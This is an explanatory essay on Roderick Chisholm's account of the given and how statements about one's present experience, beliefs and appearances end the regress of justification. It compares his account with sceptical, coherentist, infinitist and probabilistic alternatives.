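# Chisholm on the given: how reports of present experience stop the regress of justification

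## What is the regress of justification, and what did philosophers call the given?

The regress of justification is a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and of people's reasons for their beliefs. It arises because a reason for believing something is usually another belief, which needs a reason too. In *The Myth of the Given* (1964), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued that this series of reasons properly ends with certain claims about one's own present states, such as "Something now appears white to me". His argument belongs to a longer dispute over whether experience gives knowledge a starting point. Many philosophers called that starting point "the given".

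Suppose a person claims that there is a clock on the mantelpiece. Asked what justifies this claim, she might reply, in Chisholm's example, that she saw it there this morning and that no one would have taken it away. Asked what justifies her in thinking that she saw it this morning, she might say that she remembers looking at it while it rained outside. Asked how she knows that this memory is from today and not yesterday, she might say that it did not rain yesterday. Her answers are ordinary, but each one is a new claim, so she can be asked what justifies it too. The other half of her first reply, that no one would have taken the clock, starts a second series of questions, such as who has a key and how she knows. In general, she says that she knows *a* because she knows *b*, and that if she knows *b* then she also knows *a*. Asked about *b*, she brings in *c*, and so on.

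Justification here means whatever makes it reasonable for a person to believe something, whether or not the belief is true. Someone who guesses the winner of last year's World Series may be right, but he has no justification for his belief. The owner of the clock may have excellent reasons for her belief even when a burglar has just left with it, in which case her belief is justified but false. The baseball example comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Roderick M. Chisholm*, which uses it to illustrate the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, an idea that goes back to Plato.

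Chisholm explained the difference by comparing it with one in ethics. Given what later happened, killing Hitler in his cradle might have been right, but no one at the time could have foreseen those events, so it would not have been right for anyone to do it. Justification is like the second kind of rightness because it depends on the evidence a person has, not on all the truths. The regress therefore concerns justification rather than truth, since whether the clock is on the mantelpiece does not depend on anyone's reasons for believing it is. But if knowledge requires justification, and the search for justification never succeeds, then people have true beliefs at best, and no knowledge.

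### Three ways for a series of reasons to go

Sextus Empiricus gave the classic statement of the problem in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. Sextus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE, was a Pyrrhonian sceptic. Pyrrhonian sceptics set an equally strong argument against every argument they met, until they suspended judgement and, they hoped, found peace of mind. Sextus lists five "modes", or patterns of argument, that lead to this suspension. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laërtius credits them to Agrippa, an earlier sceptic.

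Three of the five modes concern giving reasons. A reason may need a further reason, which needs another, and so on without end, in which case, Sextus writes, "we possess no starting-point for our argument". Or the reasons may lead back to the disputed claim, so that the claim and the reasons each depend on the other and neither can be established first. Or the speaker may stop giving reasons and ask his audience to grant a point without proof.

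Sextus has several replies to this last move. If assuming something makes it believable, then an opponent can assume the opposite and be just as believable. If the assumption is true, the person makes it suspect by assuming it when he should have proved it, and if it is false, his argument rests on a falsehood. And if assumptions could help settle questions, one might as well assume the disputed claim itself rather than argue for it.

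The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) gives a short argument that a series of grounds has only three possible outcomes. The series either goes on forever, with a new ground each time, or it ends. If it ends, it does so either in the claim it started from or in some other claim that has no ground. Centuries before Sextus, Aristotle considered a similar division and chose the last option, ending the series in axioms.

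Scholars disagree about how much Sextus meant to establish. Jonathan Barnes reads him as condemning all three forms of argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difficulty with this reading is that a sceptic who condemned them would hold the sort of doctrine he claims to do without. On another reading, the modes are only devices for producing counter-arguments (if you assume something, I assume the opposite). The modern problem does not depend on which reading is right, because it needs only the division into three.

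Sextus did not dispute that things appear to people in various ways. He grants that honey appears sweet to us, but investigates whether it *is* sweet. He never offered this concession as a foundation for anything, and commentators still argue over whether he would have counted it as a belief. Even so, many later philosophers have looked for the end of the regress in how things appear to us.

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs and help to support the rest. They accept that the series of reasons stops, as in Sextus's third outcome, but deny that it must stop at a bare assumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article traces the view to Descartes's *Meditations* and names Chisholm as its leading proponent.

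### Lewis on the given

Chisholm (1916–1999) took his doctorate at Harvard in 1942 and spent nearly all his career after that at Brown University. At Harvard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Roderick Chisholm*, he worked mainly with Donald Williams and C. I. Lewis, whose *Mind and the World-Order* (1929) had helped to make "the given" a standard term.

Lewis found two elements in experience, the data that are simply present to the mind and the interpretation that the mind puts on them. His example, which Connolly (1973) discusses in detail in *The Given and the A Priori*, is the pen in his hand. He takes it as a pen when he means to write. He would take it as a cylinder if he wanted to illustrate a problem in solid geometry, and someone who had never come across writing might take it as a plaything. The interpretation varies with a person's purposes and past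 experience, while the given is the element that stays the same in all three cases. Lewis cannot change it by an effort of will, because however he thinks about the thing in his hand, he will not find it soft or cubical.

He added that nobody experiences the given on its own. People see trees and houses and hear voices and violins, and they identify the given by analysing this "thick experience of the world of things". He also held that the given is ineffable, because describing it means classifying it, and classifying it means relating it to other experiences that are not now present.

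The second point raises a difficulty, because it is hard to see how something that nobody can put into words could be a reason for a belief. Lewis saw this, and in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) he relied on statements he called expressive, such as "It seems as though I am seeing a red round thing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Clarence Irving Lewis*, such a statement conveys the present experience and implies nothing about any further experience, so a speaker can make a false one only by lying.

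Lewis also used a regress argument to conclude that "if anything is to be probable, something must be certain." He held that a belief about a physical object is never more than probable, since it involves predictions about future experience that may turn out false. But a belief is probable only in relation to some evidence. If that evidence is also merely probable, it needs further evidence, and unless the series ends in something certain, none of the beliefs in it is genuinely probable.

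Carl Sachs and some other recent readers think Lewis was not a foundationalist. On Sachs's reading, the given supplies thought with content, and justification comes from the coherence of beliefs. Klemick, in *Sellars's Core Critique of C. I. Lewis*, replies with passages from Lewis that seem decisive. Lewis wrote in 1946 that most parts of empirical knowledge support one another but that all of them rest on direct findings of sense. In 1952 he wrote that logical relations among beliefs do not supply "a scintilla of evidence" that any of them is even probable.

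Nelson Goodman, a former student of Lewis's, made a better objection in 1952. He argued that the statements at the bottom must have some credibility of their own but need not be certain. This counts against Lewis's slogan, but much less against the idea of a foundation, because a statement whose credibility comes from no other statement would be enough to end the series. Chisholm, writing twelve years later, states his case in terms of justification and does not use Lewis's premise about certainty.

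### Chisholm's three theses

By 1964, philosophers of very different schools believed they had refuted the idea of the given. Chisholm borrowed his title from one of them, Wilfrid Sellars, who had written about a "myth of the given" in 1956. Chisholm thought these philosophers had treated several claims as one. He separates three, stating each first with the traditional comparison of knowledge to a building and then without that comparison.

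| Thesis | As a building | In plain terms | Chisholm's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | What a person knows is a structure whose parts help to hold one another up and which, as a whole, rests on its own foundation. | Every statement we are justified in thinking we know owes its justification in part to a statement that justifies itself. | True |
| B | The foundation consists, at least in part, of the apprehension of appearances. | Some statements about appearances justify themselves. | True |
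| C | The foundation consists of the apprehension of appearances and nothing else. | Only statements about appearances justify themselves. | False |

In Chisholm's terms, a statement justifies itself, or is "self-justifying", for a person if the person's justification for thinking he knows it is simply the fact that it is true.

Chisholm calls A and B together the doctrine of the given, and he considers both essential to the empiricist tradition. B does not follow from A, because a philosopher could agree that knowledge has a foundation and deny that appearances are any part of it. Chisholm calls C the "phenomenalistic version" and points out that it does not follow from A and B. He rejects C because he thinks statements about one's own beliefs and hopes are also self-justifying, and those are not statements about appearances. Some readers found C in Lewis's 1929 book, which Chisholm thinks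 was a mistake. He says many philosophers who accepted the doctrine avoided the expression "the given" because it was associated with the more controversial parts of that book.

A requires any body of justified beliefs to rest in part on at least one self-justifying statement. Because of the words "in part", Chisholm need not claim that the owner of the clock could deduce its presence from the way things look to her, or that looks are the only basis for her beliefs. Her beliefs may also support one another, as the first version of the thesis allows.

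The plain wording is also less likely to mislead than the metaphor of a foundation. A real foundation rests on earth, which rests on more earth, so a reader could as easily conclude from the metaphor that support never ends. Chisholm insists that the doctrine is more than the consequence of a metaphor. He says people arrive at it when they try to answer certain questions about their justification for the things they know.

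### What the Socratic question asks

Chisholm's question is "What justification do I have for thinking I know this?" He calls such questions Socratic, and what we learn from answering them, "as Socrates taught, is something about ourselves". The owner of the clock learns what grounds she has for this particular claim and, more generally, what standards she uses to distinguish knowledge from something less. Chisholm thought that two groups of critics had turned against the given because they mistook this question for a different one.

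John Dewey, the American pragmatist, and philosophers close to him took the Socratic question about what justifies a belief to mean "What more can I do to verify or confirm that this is so?" The two questions call for different answers. If the owner of the clock is out in the hall, she can confirm her belief by going into the room and looking. This will give her a new reason for it, but it won't tell her what reason she had in the hall. "This appears white to me" is a poor answer to Dewey's question because it doesn't describe a test. In Chisholm's view, these philosophers rejected answers to the Socratic question because they were bad answers to their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Lewis, he had made much the same complaint against Goodman, arguing that the prospect of confirming a belief later does not supply the grounds that distinguish it now from a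 lucky guess.

Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein took the question of what justifies a belief as a challenge to it. In ordinary conversation, "What justifies you in thinking that this is a table?" does suggest that it may not be one, and the question is out of place when nobody has any cause for suspicion. Chisholm agrees with them about ordinary conversation, and he calls their mistake about the philosophical question understandable. He largely blames the way earlier philosophers, following Descartes, Bertrand Russell and Edmund Husserl, had used the words "doubt", "certainty" and "incorrigibility". They asked whether "doubtful" statements, such as the one about the clock, rest on others that are certain. Anyone who takes "doubtful" in its usual sense will rightly answer that this question rests on a false assumption, because the statement about the clock is not doubtful at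 all. Asking what justifies the statement does not assume that it is doubtful.

Chisholm compares epistemology to logic. When Aristotle asked what was wrong with an invalid form of syllogism (an argument from two premises to a conclusion), he already knew which forms were good and which were bad. He wanted to find the rule that separates them. Lewis had described epistemology in the same way, as a "critique of cogency" that starts from cases people have already sorted into good and bad.

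This answers the charge that the question is confused, but it assumes that the woman knows about the clock, which Sextus would not have granted. An inquiry that starts from that assumption cannot prove it to someone who doubts it. Chisholm accepted this limitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him, he started from the view that people have knowledge of the external world, and he did not assume he could refute scepticism. He even said that one could choose between starting from examples of knowledge and starting from a criterion for it only by begging the question. Sextus's division into three is still a problem for him, though. Someone who knows there is a clock on the mantelpiece has reasons for thinking so, and her reasons, too, must go on without end, come round in a circle, or stop.

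## Why not justify claims without end, in a circle, or by observation alone?

Chisholm lists the possible responses to the regress, and he thinks his list covers every view worth considering. A philosopher might refuse to answer the questions about what justifies a claim, saying that they rest on a false assumption. She might keep answering them without end, or answer in a circle. Or she might stop at a particular claim and say that an experience or observation justifies it, that nothing justifies it, that it justifies itself, or that it is neither justified nor unjustified.

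Chisholm replies to the refusal by saying that Dewey and Wittgenstein's followers mistook the Socratic question for a different one. He then discusses the remaining responses in order.

### Reasons without end

Chisholm's example of endless justification is an argument he reconstructs from *Experience and Prediction* (1938), by the logical empiricist Hans Reichenbach. To justify accepting a statement, a person must show that it is probable. On Reichenbach's theory, a statement about probability is really about frequencies. "This letter will probably arrive tomorrow" means that most letters of this kind arrive the next day. (More exactly, the probability that an *a* is a *b* is the limit that the proportion of *b*s among the *a*s approaches.) The person must then show that this statement about frequency is also probable, which requires a statement about a frequency of frequencies, and so on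 without end. Reichenbach compared knowledge to "an elastic net of probability connections floating in open space".

He did not think anyone had to take infinitely many steps. He said that at some point we must simply guess, and that the whole system rests on "blind posits", statements we treat as true without having shown that they are even probable. He thought philosophers wanted a framework of certainty instead only because they still held on to some rationalism.

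Chisholm answers that Reichenbach escapes the regress only by giving up the concept of justification. The discussion began from the difference between knowledge and a lucky guess, and blind posits are guesses. If an argument leads to the conclusion that knowledge is a system of blind posits, one of its premises must be false. Chisholm is willing to accept the frequency definition of probability, although he notes that many people find it too narrow. He rejects the premise that a person must show that a statement is probable to justify accepting it. He adds that Reichenbach never states this premise, but the argument depends on something like it.

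He says there are good reasons for rejecting the premise but does not give them. One reason is that having good evidence is different from showing that one has it. The owner of the clock is justified in thinking it is on the mantelpiece because she saw it there this morning, even though she has never worked out how often clocks stay where people last saw them. If she does not have to show that each statement is probable, Reichenbach's series, from a statement to its probability and then to the probability of that second claim, does not start. But the ordinary regress remains, because someone can still ask what justifies her in thinking she saw the clock.

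### Answers that come round in a circle

Chisholm approaches circular justification through the coherence theory of truth. According to this theory, a proposition is true because it fits into the right system of propositions, not because it corresponds to something outside the system. A false story can be perfectly consistent, so defenders of the theory need more than consistency to pick out the right system. The American philosopher Brand Blanshard said it was the one "in which everything real and possible is coherently included".

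Some logical empiricists faced the same difficulty in the 1930s, when they disagreed about the status of observation reports. Otto Neurath held that scientists can compare statements only with other statements, and may reject even an observation report that conflicts with the rest. Moritz Schlick objected that a consistent fairy tale would then be as true as a history book. He wanted to test science against what a person observes at the moment of observing it. Carl Hempel, who took Neurath's side, replied in 1935 that the true statements are those in the system "actually adopted by mankind", and especially by "the scientists in our culture circle".

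Chisholm does not try to settle this dispute, because he thinks it concerns truth and has no bearing on his question, which is about justification. Suppose that "There is a clock on the mantelpiece" is true because it belongs to Blanshard's system, or to Hempel's. The owner of the clock can still ask what justifies her in thinking that the statement belongs to that system, and the possible answers are the same as before.

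This is a good reply to anyone who offers a theory of truth as a solution to the regress. But a philosopher can also hold that coherence *justifies* beliefs, a view Chisholm barely discusses. He mentions in a note that Blanshard thought we can justify some beliefs, for ordinary purposes, by showing that they fit with present knowledge. The kind of coherentism that matters for the regress generalises this idea.

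Coherentists deny that justification runs in a line from one belief to the next. If it did, a circle of beliefs could not justify any of its members, because each would have to be justified before it could be justified. *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* (Bonjour, 1978) explains that coherentists avoid this result by treating the whole system of beliefs as what is primarily justified, because its parts fit together. An individual belief is then justified by belonging to the system. The owner of the clock believes that she saw it this morning, that it rained at the time, that yesterday was dry and that nobody else has a key. For a coherentist, none of these beliefs has to be justified before the others. Bonjour, who later became a leading defender of coherentism, traced the idea to a 1920 book by Bernard Bosanquet and admitted that nobody had yet worked it out in detail.

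We can ask Chisholm's question of this view too. What justifies the owner of the clock in thinking that her beliefs hang together? She has to know what her beliefs are before she can compare them, so comparing them cannot tell her what they are. She will have to say something like "I do believe that I saw the clock", which is one of the claims at which Chisholm thinks the questions stop. A coherentist could reply that her beliefs only need to cohere, whether or not she knows that they do. This may be a defensible account of justification, but it no longer answers the Socratic question, which was about the grounds she can find for herself.

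### Seeing a key

If the questions do stop, observation seems the most natural place. Rudolf Carnap, another logical empiricist, argued in 1936 that testing a statement involves two operations, comparing it with statements scientists have already accepted and confronting it with observation. He thought that his colleagues who favoured coherence had lost sight of the second operation. He described this operation with simple "acceptance rules". If one is hungry, one may accept "I am hungry", and if one sees a key, one may accept "There lies a key". Carnap called such rules trivial, as long as no foreign language or new terms are involved. According to Chisholm, he seemed to believe that they made the old problems about the given unnecessary.

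The rule about the key does not end the regress. Suppose someone asks a person what justifies her in thinking that a key lies there, and she says that she sees it. Her seeing the key needs no justification, because seeing is not a claim. But Chisholm points out that someone can still ask what justifies her in thinking that what she sees is a key. If she does see that it is a key, she will have an answer, for instance that it is shaped like a key, that it is in the lock, and that she remembers a key usually being there. This answer relies partly on memory, which raises questions of its own.

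A person can also see a key without being justified in accepting that there is one. Someone may have disguised the key so well that she looks straight at it without recognising it. In Chisholm's other example, Mr Jones is a thief, but nobody else knows it. Everyone who sees him sees a thief, but none of them is justified in saying "There is a thief". Carnap's rule therefore allows people to accept statements they have no justification for accepting. Requiring the person to see *that* the thing is a key could repair the rule, but it would then apply only to someone who already takes the thing to be a key, and we would still need to explain what justifies her in doing so.

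The example shows that "I see a key" is the wrong place to stop, but it does not prove that an experience can never justify a claim without the help of another claim. A defender of observation might say that the woman's ability to recognise keys is enough, and that her remarks about the lock are extra support. Chisholm argues that since the question has an answer, the questioning has not reached its proper end. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what her grounds are, but less persuasive as an argument that she would have had no justification without them. He also treats Carnap's two rules differently, because he thinks the questions do stop at "I am hungry" and that Carnap was wrong to group it with the statement about the key.

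### Hempel's postulates

Some logical empiricists concluded instead that when a statement is checked against observation, nothing justifies the observation report. In 1952 Hempel published theses on empirical certainty, with replies to critics including Sellars and Chisholm. He wrote that experiences cause us to accept such reports, but that within a system of beliefs the reports work like postulates "for which no grounds are offered".

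This sounds like the bare assumption that Sextus ridiculed. Bonjour objects to any view of this kind because the beliefs at the end of the series cannot justify anything that rests on them if they are arbitrary. Hempel saw the danger and called the word "postulate" misleading. He explained that we do not act arbitrarily when we accept a report on the basis of direct experience. We offer no grounds because describing the evidence "would simply mean to repeat the experiential statement itself".

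Chisholm thinks this explanation undermines the claim that the reports are unjustified. If a person would describe her evidence for a statement by repeating the statement, then she has evidence, and the statement expresses it. He concludes that justification can properly stop at such a statement. However, of the statements that scientists call observations, Hempel's description seems to fit only the few that resemble "I am hungry". A person asked for her evidence that a key is lying there can describe the object's shape and location without repeating that it is a key. The same is true of statements about pointer readings and the colour of litmus paper.

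### Klein's defence of endless reasons

Chisholm's representative of endless justification was Reichenbach, who did not really believe in it, since he ended the regress with guesses. Fourteen years after Chisholm, Bonjour could find no important philosopher who had accepted an endless regress, except possibly Charles Peirce. Bonjour quickly dismissed the idea, partly because it would require an ordinary person to hold infinitely many beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, philosophers began to treat the view as a serious rival only in the early twenty-first century. Its best-known defender is Peter Klein.

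Infinitists hold that there is always room for a further reason. In *Infinitism*, Klein argues for this by asking what makes any stopping place a proper one. Suppose a foundationalist stops at some belief, *E*. If he cannot say what is special about *E*, it is arbitrary to stop there and not one step earlier or later. If he names a special property, *F*, Klein asks whether having *F* makes *E* more likely to be true. If the answer is "no" or "I don't know", stopping at *E* is still arbitrary. If it is "yes", the foundationalist has given a further reason for believing *E*, so the series continues. Klein shows that naming a property is not enough by inventing a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who thinks that beliefs formed on a Wednesday need no reasons. Nobody holds this view, because nobody thinks that forming a belief on a Wednesday makes it more likely to be true.

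Klein uses the same argument against coherentists of Bonjour's kind. For them, the special property that justifies a belief is membership in a coherent system, so Klein, following Ernest Sosa, calls their view one-step foundationalism. They too must say whether beliefs with this property are likely to be true.

The usual reply is that Klein confuses having a justified belief with being justified in thinking that one's belief is justified. A child can be justified in believing that she is cold without having any view about which properties make beliefs reliable. Klein accepts the distinction for propositions, but says that once someone has raised the question, the person must be able to defend her right to go on believing. *Arbitrary Foundations?* (2015), a paper on this objection, replies that foundationalists need not accept arbitrary beliefs. That much is surely right, since they can require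 foundational beliefs to have a good-making property. But Klein's question is harder for Chisholm to avoid than for other foundationalists, because a person who answers the Socratic question is already reflecting on her own knowledge. Chisholm therefore needs an answer that she can give, and it has to explain why "because it does appear white to me" differs from "because it is Wednesday".

Infinitism faces the difficulty that people don't live long enough to give infinitely many reasons. Klein requires only that the reasons be available to a person, who needs to produce only as many as the occasion demands. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg 2017) quotes his explanation of why people stop: "We get tired. We have to eat." This deals with the shortage of time, but a further worry is that each reason in the series is justified only if the next one is. R. J. Hankinson, in a commentary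 on Sextus, compares this to an endless train without a locomotive. Each carriage is pulled by the one ahead, but nothing explains why the train is moving at all.

### An endless chain that gives 0.8

Atkinson and Peijnenburg think the train is a bad comparison when support is probabilistic. They begin with a mistake in C. I. Lewis's argument that probability requires certainty. Lewis multiplied the probabilities along the chain. If a claim has a probability of 0.99 given a second claim, and the second has a probability of 0.99 given a third, the first claim's probability seems to shrink with every step. It would be below 0.01 after five hundred steps and zero in an endless chain.

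Lewis had forgotten that a claim may be true even if the claim supporting it is false. Take one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's own examples, a bacterium called Barbara. Experiments have shown that a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother has it, and with probability 0.04 if its mother lacks it. Let P₀ be the probability that Barbara has the trait, P₁ the probability that her mother has it, and so on back through her ancestors. Then

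P₀ = 0.99 × P₁ + 0.04 × (1 − P₁) = 0.04 + 0.95 × P₁.

The same equation connects P₁ with P₂, so we can put 0.04 + 0.95 × P₂ in place of P₁:

P₀ = 0.04 + (0.04 × 0.95) + (0.95² × P₂).

Each further generation adds another term and leaves one unknown probability at the end, multiplied by a higher power of 0.95. Because these powers shrink towards zero, the unknown matters less and less. If the generations go back forever, it drops out:

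P₀ = 0.04 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.04 ÷ 0.05 = 0.8.

In general, if the two probabilities are α and β, the first claim in an endless chain has probability β ÷ (1 − α + β). The next table shows that when a chain does end, the probability of the first claim depends heavily on the last one if the chain is short, and hardly at all if it is long.

| Claims between the first and the last | Probability of the first if the last is certainly true | Probability of the first if the last is certainly false |
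|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.981 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 0.914 | 0.345 |
| 25 | 0.853 | 0.589 |
| 100 | 0.801 | 0.796 |
| No end | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Reichenbach had pointed out Lewis's omission at a meeting in December 1951. Lewis doubted that the correction would help and challenged him to prove that such a series could converge to any number other than zero. Reichenbach died in April 1953 without doing so. Bertrand Russell had made the same mistake in a 1948 book and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him.

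The calculation refutes Lewis's argument, but it has limits. If each claim in the chain followed with certainty from the next, the chain would not determine any probability for the first. The 0.8 also depends on the 0.04, the chance that a claim is true even though the reason offered for it is false. If a bacterium could never have the trait unless its mother did, that chance would be zero, and the endless chain would give the first claim a probability of zero, just as Lewis thought. It is odd for a defence of endless reasons to depend on claims being true when the reasons for them are false. The table also raises a problem for some infinitists. Klein has written that a belief's justification grows as its believer gives more reasons, but the table shows that when the last claim is certain, lengthening the chain *lowers* the probability of the first.

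### Justification or only a number?

Frederik Herzberg proved in *The Consistency of Probabilistic Regresses* (2013) that endless chains of this kind are consistent. But a claim can have a consistent probability without being justified. Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree. They hold that probabilistic support is necessary but not sufficient for justification, and they say they do not know what else is needed.

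An older objection to endless chains is that anyone can build one for any claim. "The clock is on the mantelpiece" follows from "The clock is on the mantelpiece and Paris is in France", which follows from the same claim with a third unrelated fact added, and so on without end. "The clock is *not* on the mantelpiece" can be supported in the same way, so if such chains justified their first claims, they would justify everything. Klein replies that the later claims must also be available to the person as reasons. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that probabilities like 0.99 and 0.04 are not simply made up. Someone could invent figures that make any claim probable, but the figures for the bacteria come from counting bacteria in a laboratory.

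This reply is convincing about the bacteria, but a biologist asked why she thinks Barbara probably has the trait would cite the experiments and do the sum. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* presses this objection. Someone who accepts the two probabilities can deduce the result in a few lines, so her justification comes from the probabilities and the deduction, not from a chain of endlessly many ancestors. If she instead based her belief about Barbara on a belief about Barbara's mother, and that on a belief about the grandmother, and so on, she would never reach a belief whose justification didn't depend on the next. Roche (2018), in *Foundationalism with infinite regresses of probabilistic support*, also argues that foundationalists can accept the mathematical result and that their view has room for such chains.

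Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that these probabilities are unlike traditional foundations, because we learn from them only what to expect *if* something else is true. They add that we can question these probabilities too and support them by further chains. But the biologist can question them only by asking what justifies her in thinking that the figure is 0.99. She will mention her records, and what she remembers or seems to see in them. The Socratic questions then start again from a new claim, and the 0.8 does not help her answer them.

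### What the elimination proves

Bonjour remarks that an argument by elimination is never conclusive until someone has examined the remaining option, which might have faults as serious as those of the others. He suspects that basic beliefs do have such faults. Chisholm's list would also have gaps if he had offered it as a proof that some claims justify themselves. He says only that he *thinks* the list is complete. He gives no reasons against Reichenbach's premise, discusses coherence almost entirely as a theory of truth, and could not have known Klein's version of endless justification.

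Chisholm mostly claims less than a proof. He says that we are "led to" the doctrine of the given when we try to answer certain questions, and he introduces the four ways of stopping with the words "If our questions about justification do have a proper stopping place". He presents the doctrine as a finding, reached by starting with people who know things, asking for their grounds, and following the answers. Zalabardo observes that even if every defence against a persistent sceptic must continue without end, go in a circle or stop, someone still has to explain how this harms our knowledge. Chisholm can leave that explanation to others because he does not argue for stopping places from the threat of scepticism alone, though he comes close once, when he says that if no belief justifies itself, it is "problematic whether any belief or statement is justified at all".

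Chisholm still has to rule out the alternatives, because his thesis A concerns *every* statement that we are justified in thinking we know. Following the questions about a clock or a key can show that some series of reasons lead to claims of the right kind, but not that every series must. His case against coherence and endless reasons is too brief to rule them out. Even showing that some series lead to such claims requires real examples of what Hempel described, claims for which a person can state her evidence only by repeating the claim, and "There lies a key" is not one.

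## How does the answer "because I have this experience" end the questioning?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces Chisholm's questions to the point where they stop, using a case like this one. A woman looks out of her office window and says that there is a tree outside, and someone asks what justifies her in thinking so. "I see a tree" is a good answer because it gives her evidence, which is what the questioner wants to know. Repeating "There is a tree" would not do that, however obvious the tree may be. She need not have said to herself before that she sees a tree, or inferred from it that there is a tree. It is enough that she already had the evidence when she was asked.

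"I see a tree" is a new claim, though, and people sometimes dream or hallucinate that they see trees. Asked what justifies her in thinking that she sees one, she can reply "I seem to see a tree". She would be in this state even if she were dreaming, so her reply does not imply that there is anything outside her window. (Each step also relies on a rule connecting the two statements, for instance that someone who seems to see a tree, and has no evidence that she doesn't, is justified in thinking that she does see one.)

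If she is then asked what justifies her in thinking that she *seems* to see a tree, she can only say that she does seem to see one. Daylight and open eyes help to explain why she has the experience, but they don't justify her in thinking that she has it, since she could have it in a dream, at night, with her eyes shut. Her answer repeats the statement in question. Saying "There is a tree" at the first step would have done the same and been useless, but Chisholm thinks that repeating the statement is the right answer here.

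### A belief and the statement that one has it

Chisholm explains the difference with the example of a man who says "I believe that Socrates is mortal". If we ask what justifies him in believing that Socrates is mortal, he can answer that Socrates is a human being and that human beings die, and we can then ask what justifies those claims. But we can also ask what justifies him in thinking that he has this belief. Chisholm admits that this question is strange, and says the only appropriate reply is "simply the fact that I do believe that Socrates is mortal".

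Repeating a belief answers only the question of whether the person holds it. Someone who believes for no reason that Socrates was left-handed is not justified in that belief, but he is justified in saying that he holds it. Chisholm quotes C. J. Ducasse, one of his teachers at Brown, who wrote that "the occurrence of belief is its own evidence". The belief is evidence that it occurs, not that Socrates was left-handed.

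Repeating a statement usually does not justify it. If someone claims to know that there can be no life on the moon, and we ask for his justification, Chisholm says it would be "inappropriate, and impertinent" for him just to repeat that there can be no life there. He should mention some other fact, such as that the moon has too little oxygen to support life. But if he says that he *believes* there can be no life on the moon, and we ask what justifies him in thinking that he believes it, the oxygen is irrelevant, and he can only say that he does believe it.

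The same distinction applies if someone asks the woman why she thinks it is a tree that she seems to see, and not a tall bush. She might point out the trunk, which is her reason for taking the thing to be a tree, but not her reason for thinking that she takes it to be one. So the question does not restart the series of questions, at least when "I seem to see a tree" means that she takes herself to be seeing one.

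### Hoping, remembering, seeing and appearing

Chisholm gives other examples besides belief. If a man says that he hopes to come tomorrow, and we ask what justifies him in thinking that he hopes this, he can only reply that he does hope to come. Chisholm treats thinking, desiring, wondering, loving and hating the same way, provided that the attitudes are the speaker's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first edition of his *Theory of Knowledge* (1966) also includes fearing and intending. In 1964 he says that "by no means all" statements about one's own attitudes justify themselves, but he does not say which ones he excludes.

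Saying "I remember" does not end the questioning. I can remember posting a letter only if I did post it, and people sometimes discover that an event they thought they remembered never happened. So it makes sense to ask what justifies me in thinking that I remember posting the letter, and I can answer that I *think* I remember. This may be the only answer I have, but it is a different statement from the one in question, because it could be true even if the letter is still in my pocket. If someone then asks what justifies me in thinking that I think I remember, I can only repeat that I think I remember.

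Statements of the form "I see X" don't end the questioning either, for the same reason. In the 1977 edition of *Theory of Knowledge*, Chisholm imagines someone who says that he sees Mr Smith. A reasonable man, he writes, would not defend this merely by saying that he does see Mr Smith. "I see Mr Smith" is partly about the speaker, but it is also about who is in front of him, and he needs evidence for that, such as the man's face or his walk. "I think that I see Mr Smith" is only about the speaker. Carnap's example "I am hungry" can also end the questioning, but his "I see a key" has the same problem as "I see Mr Smith".

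None of this establishes thesis B, that some statements about *appearances* justify themselves. People often say "appears" just to be cautious. "It appears to me that General de Gaulle was successful" usually means that the speaker is inclined to believe he was. Such a statement may justify itself, but only as a statement about belief. Chisholm needs a use of "appears" that describes how things look, taste or feel, and he finds it in Augustine.

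Augustine argued against the sceptics of Plato's Academy by giving examples of things he knew, such as that something appeared white to him, tasted sweet or felt cold. He wrote that someone who tastes a thing can swear that it is sweet to his palate, and that "no trickery of the Greeks can dispossess him of that knowledge". Chisholm agrees, and holds that a person asked what justifies him in thinking that something appears white to him can only say that it does.

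The sentence "This appears white to me" implies that something appears white, but in a dream or a hallucination there may be no such thing. Chisholm therefore prefers the awkward sentence "I am appeared white to", which reports the experience without mentioning an object.

### Why the answer is not a circle

*Theory of Knowledge* turns the pattern into a formula, which the American philosopher William Alston (1980) quotes and examines in *Some Remarks on Chisholm's Epistemology*. Usually, Chisholm writes, a person justifies one claim by citing another that is "evident" to him, meaning that he has the degree of justification for it that knowledge requires. A doctor who thinks she knows that a patient has a certain disorder may cite the evident fact that he has certain symptoms, and we can then ask what makes the symptoms evident. The questions reach a proper stopping place when someone asks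 "What justifies me in thinking I know that *a* is *F*?" and the right answer is "simply the fact that *a* is *F*". (The phrase "thinking I know" is ambiguous, since what needs justifying might be the claim itself or the claim to know it.)

In Chisholm's example, a man is thinking about "a city he takes to be Albuquerque". If the man said that he was thinking about Albuquerque, he might have the wrong city in mind, and he would need evidence that he had the right one. He needs no such evidence if he says only what he takes the city to be.

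The formula looks like the smallest possible circle, in which a claim directly supports itself. Suppose, as an example of a real circle, that the clock's owner says it is on the mantelpiece because nobody has taken it, and that nobody has taken it because it is still on the mantelpiece. Alston (1976) explains in *Two Types of Foundationalism* what is wrong with this reasoning. She is justified in the first belief only if she is justified in the second, and in the second only if she is justified in the first. Together these conditions imply that she is justified in believing the clock is there only if she is justified in believing it is there, which is true but does not settle whether she *is* justified.

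Chisholm's answer has a different form:

- In a circle, a person is justified in believing *p* only if she is justified in believing *p*.
- At a stopping place, if *p* is true, she is justified in believing *p*.

The second condition mentions justification only once. If a man believes that Socrates is mortal, that fact is enough to justify him in thinking that he believes it. He does not first have to be justified in thinking so. The sentence he repeats when he answers states the fact that justifies him, and it does not need support as a premise would, because facts, unlike claims, do not need justification.

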